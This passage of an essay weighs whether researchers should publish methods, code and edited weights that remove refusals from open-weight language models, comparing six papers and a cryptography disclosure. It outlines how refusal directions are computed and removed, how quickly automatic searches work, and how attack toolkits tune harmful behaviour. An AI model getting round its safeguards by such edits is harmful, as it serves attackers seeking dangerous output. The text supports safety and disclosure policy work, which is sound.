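Holding back one part does little to stop a skilled person who has the others. Anyone with the code can recompute the direction. In Young's comparison of older and newer models, an automatic direction-based search took a median of 18 minutes on one high-end chip for models with 22 to 32 billion parameters. If he had published his code but no edited models, a capable attacker would have needed about that much extra computing time per model.

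### What six papers released

All six papers compared here came with public code. They differ in what else the researchers released and how much they explained.

| Paper | Released | Held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Method, code, one jailbreak text | Nothing stated | Fine-tuning could already remove refusals |
| Chang and colleagues | Method, code | Nothing stated | None, though they name the risk |
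| Yang and colleagues | Method, code, some unfiltered outputs | Nothing stated | None |
| Hossain and colleagues | Toolkit of attacks, defences and tests | Nothing mentioned | Defences need a common test |
| Lim and colleagues | Method, code, shortened outputs | Full harmful outputs, any ready-made attack package | The result helps people make steering safer |
| Young | Code, settings, logs, 41 edited models | Five edited models, all harmful responses | Similar models were already public, and exact copies let others repeat the tests |

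Arditi and colleagues thought their method would not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already strip a model's safeguards, but they conceded that their simpler method "marginally lowers the bar". They also expected the danger to grow as models improved, so their argument needs rechecking for each new generation. Open models in 2024 had fairly limited abilities for an attacker to unlock, whereas GLM-5.3 can write working browser exploits.

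Chang and colleagues warn in their conclusion that malicious actors could suppress reflection to help a jailbreak succeed, and they call for secure ways to build reflection into models. They don't explain how they weighed this risk against releasing their code. Their experiments used small models and arithmetic problems, so the release probably did little harm, but it would have been useful for them to say so.

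In their impact statement, Yang and colleagues identify no consequence they felt they had to highlight. Yet their appendices open with a warning about unfiltered text from jailbroken models, and in their main result they identify the chain of thought as a possible target for attack. They could also have mentioned the defence they propose, which detects a refusal signal in the activations and suppresses the chain of thought. The criminal police office of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, partly funded the work.

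Lim and colleagues used only public models and existing test prompts, shortened or redacted the harmful answers they printed, and distributed no ready-to-use attack. They point out that ordinary users of a hosted model cannot make the edit, because it requires access to the activations. Everyone has that access with open models, so this is reassuring only for hosted ones. Shortening or redacting the harmful answers keeps the paper from spreading them, but hardly slows down someone who runs the public code on their own copy of a model.

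Young's release is the most extensive and the hardest to judge. He made 46 edited models and put 36 on Hugging Face without restriction. He withheld the five based on Gemma 2 27B because Google's terms for that model forbid attempts to get around its safety filters, and he was unsure whether he could redistribute them. The other five, based on OLMo 2 32B, require an access request, which the site approves automatically. Young says this records who downloads them but does not restrict access.

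He put the OLMo 2 models behind an automatic gate, which lets in anyone with an account, because he had found no public version of OLMo 2 with its refusals removed. He had found one for each of the other nine original models, including Gemma 2 27B. The models he withheld therefore had public substitutes, while the OLMo 2 models gave attackers something new. The licence explains why he withheld the first group, but based on marginal risk, he would have withheld the OLMo 2 models instead. The harm is probably small in practice, since OLMo 2 is old and the edit is quick to make. A stronger model with no altered copy in circulation would need more protection than an automatic gate.

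His argument is stronger for some of the other models. A public copy of Qwen3.8 27B already refused fewer requests than any of his edited versions, so his versions gave an attacker no reason to switch.

### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more, and argue that the answer varies between fields. How much publication helps either group depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. For defenders, it also depends on whether publication brings more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread.

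Ordinary software is a favourable case for publishing flaws. A researcher who finds one normally tells the vendor first, the vendor writes a patch, and users install it. Publication then pressures slow vendors and teaches other programmers to avoid the mistake. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed this reasoning from computer security, although many AI problems have no equivalent of a patch.

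Because Llama 3.1 has open weights, telling Meta privately about a new way to remove the model's refusals would not protect the copies people have already downloaded.

Developers can still harden later models. Arditi and colleagues published the refusal direction, and Yu and colleagues used it to build a defence, ReFAT, the same year. But this only helps if developers use such defences, and Casper and colleagues found no developers that reported using them. So far, publication has done more to help researchers design defences than to protect released models.

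A company that steers an open model to abstain less can read the paper by Lim and colleagues, test its own system on harmful requests the same day, and remove the edit if the model now refuses fewer of them. Reporting an accidental side effect therefore has a clearer benefit for defenders than publishing a slightly better attack.

Keeping a method secret also achieves little delay when many people are looking for it. Suppose each team has an independent 5% chance per month of finding the method. The chance that nobody finds it within six months is about 74% (0.95⁶) with one team looking, but only about 5% (0.95⁶⁰) with ten.

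Refusal removal is closer to the second case, and much of the work on it happens outside academia. The optimisation-based edit in Young's comparison first appeared as a proposed change to a public software project. He knew of no published evaluation of it before his own. If academics had published nothing about the method, attackers would still have had it, and developers would have known less about how well it worked.

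### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

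This fits the conditions that Shevlane and Dafoe set out. A solution exists, because the newer post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Installing it everywhere takes time, and the method would help attackers in the meantime. The two companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Keeping the method secret gives only limited protection. If two companies found the weaknesses separately, a third group may find them too, and according to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The public warning therefore matters as much as withholding the method, because owners of vulnerable systems can learn from it that they need to act quickly.

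Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, whereas many deployed systems were at risk when the company withheld details.

Publishing an attack also lets others check it. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), anyone can verify a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers keys. A claimed speed-up, such as the AES result, is harder to verify, and even with a computer-checked proof, an expert must confirm that the theorem states the right thing. Outsiders can't run either kind of check on the December findings.

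| Question | Weaknesses in cryptography | Known ways to remove refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the method anyway? | Possibly, in time | They already have it |
| Is there a solution? | Yes, the post-quantum standards | Partial ones, for future models |
| Can it reach existing systems? | Yes, but slowly | No, because attackers keep old copies |
| What does secrecy gain? | Time to replace systems | Almost nothing |

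If researchers discovered a new and much stronger edit shortly before a major release, the situation would be closer to the cryptography case. They would have good reason to contact the developer before publishing, because the developer could test the unreleased model against the edit and postpone releasing the weights if the results were bad. Neither Lim and colleagues nor Young mentions contacting developers in their ethics statements, though doing so would have achieved little for the models they studied, which had already been released.

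### The case for openness

Researchers exposed the weaknesses of SEAM and TAR by attacking them with public methods. If outsiders had access only to TAR's published scores and not its models, they might still believe the first claims about it.

Hossain and colleagues had a similar experience with RSN-Tune, a defence meant to preserve safety when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data. They found no measurable benefit from their own reimplementation or from the original code, which made a mistake in their reimplementation a less likely explanation.

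Brugere and colleagues could not do that check for ReFAT because its code was not public. Withholding a defence's code does little to hinder attackers, but it can leave developers unable to tell which defence to use.

The case for publishing edited weights is weaker. Young argues that other researchers need the exact models he tested, because rebuilding them gives slightly different results. When he rebuilt four optimisation-based models on a different type of chip, the number of refusals changed by 5 to 9 out of 100, compared with at most 2 on the original machine. He adds that fixed copies help people test defences and tools for detecting edits. These are real benefits, but he could have provided most of them by sharing the weights only with researchers who asked.

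### The case for restraint

After reading the 2024 paper, anyone could in principle have removed refusals, but most people would not have known how. Automatic tools then let people do it without understanding how it worked, and downloading an already edited model let them skip the editing. Each step increases the number of people who can use the method, even though the scientific finding stays the same.

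This is a reason to be more cautious about the last steps, such as releasing a finished model, than about publishing the finding. Researchers seldom learn anything from a finished model without refusals that they could not learn from the measured effect and the code, yet the model is the part that unskilled people can use. If it is also more capable than any altered model already public, there is a strong case for withholding it.

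Attack code is a harder case. A single script from Hossain and colleagues runs a chosen set of attacks on a model and searches for the settings that make the model most harmful while preserving its abilities. Developers need this kind of test before releasing weights, but attackers could also use it to find an effective attack. It probably helps developers more, because they need to know how well a model resists all the attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works and already has simpler tools.

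Deciding whether to publish harmful outputs is easier. Young kept the text of the responses private but released a label for each one showing whether the judge counted it as a refusal. This lets others recompute his refusal rates without reading thousands of harmful answers. A trusted second team should also have access to a sample of the responses, because the labels alone don't show whether the judge was correct.

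### Existing rules

Few formal rules apply to research on these edits. University ethics boards review research on people and personal data. Young's study involved neither, so it needed no review, even though it produced dozens of models without working safeguards.

Machine-learning conferences mostly ask authors to reflect on their work. ICML requires an impact statement but has offered a standard sentence for authors who see nothing particular to discuss, which Yang and colleagues used. The NeurIPS checklist includes questions about negative social effects and about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, and authors may answer no if they justify it. Association for Computational Linguistics conferences require a limitations section and encourage an ethics section.

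These requirements can prompt useful explanations, as the statement by Lim and colleagues shows, but they don't specify what to withhold. Asking authors about dangerous data would also fail to identify an abstention edit, because researchers can compute the edit's direction from harmless questions. A better checklist would cover how the edit affects refusals, whether the release includes edited weights, and whether a comparable altered model is already public.

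Security researchers conventionally tell the vendor about a flaw before publishing it, but this assumes that the vendor can repair the product. Licences can restrict releases more directly. The Gemma 2 licence was the only rule that visibly stopped a release in the six papers. Most of the other models Young edited had an Apache licence, which allowed him to redistribute them. He added conditions on their use, but acknowledges that a licence "is not a technical control".

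### A new result on doubt or reflection

A team that favours openness would publish the finding, the measured effect, the code and the direction. It could argue that a fraudster can already prompt a model to sound confident, and that suppressing self-checking usually makes the model worse at hard problems. Publication would also help researchers who want to protect doubt or self-checking, because they will need an attack to train and test their defence against.

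A team that favours restraint would publish the finding and the measured effect but keep the edited weights private, mainly because someone might download an overconfident copy without knowing what had changed. It might also withhold the direction, since the one that Zhuang and colleagues computed worked on two similar models without being extracted again. Withholding the direction would achieve little if the team published the code.

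For most results of this kind, the open approach is better, but the team should not post the edited weights, since other researchers can make their own copy from the code. If the team does need to share them, it should approve requests individually and state in the model's description that the edit suppresses doubt or checking.

Before publishing, the team should test whether the edit also makes the model answer harmful requests. The hedging and self-checking experiments described earlier did not measure this, and the abstention results suggest it could happen. If the model still refuses these requests, the team can publish the code without much concern. If refusals fall sharply, the team has found another way to remove safeguards. Leaving harmful prompts out of the release would not protect anyone in that case, because the method doesn't need them.

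In that case, the team should publish the finding and the measured effect promptly, so that companies steering their own models can check both. It should send the code privately to developers who are about to release weights, and set a date a few weeks later for publishing it. A longer delay would not protect the models people have already downloaded.
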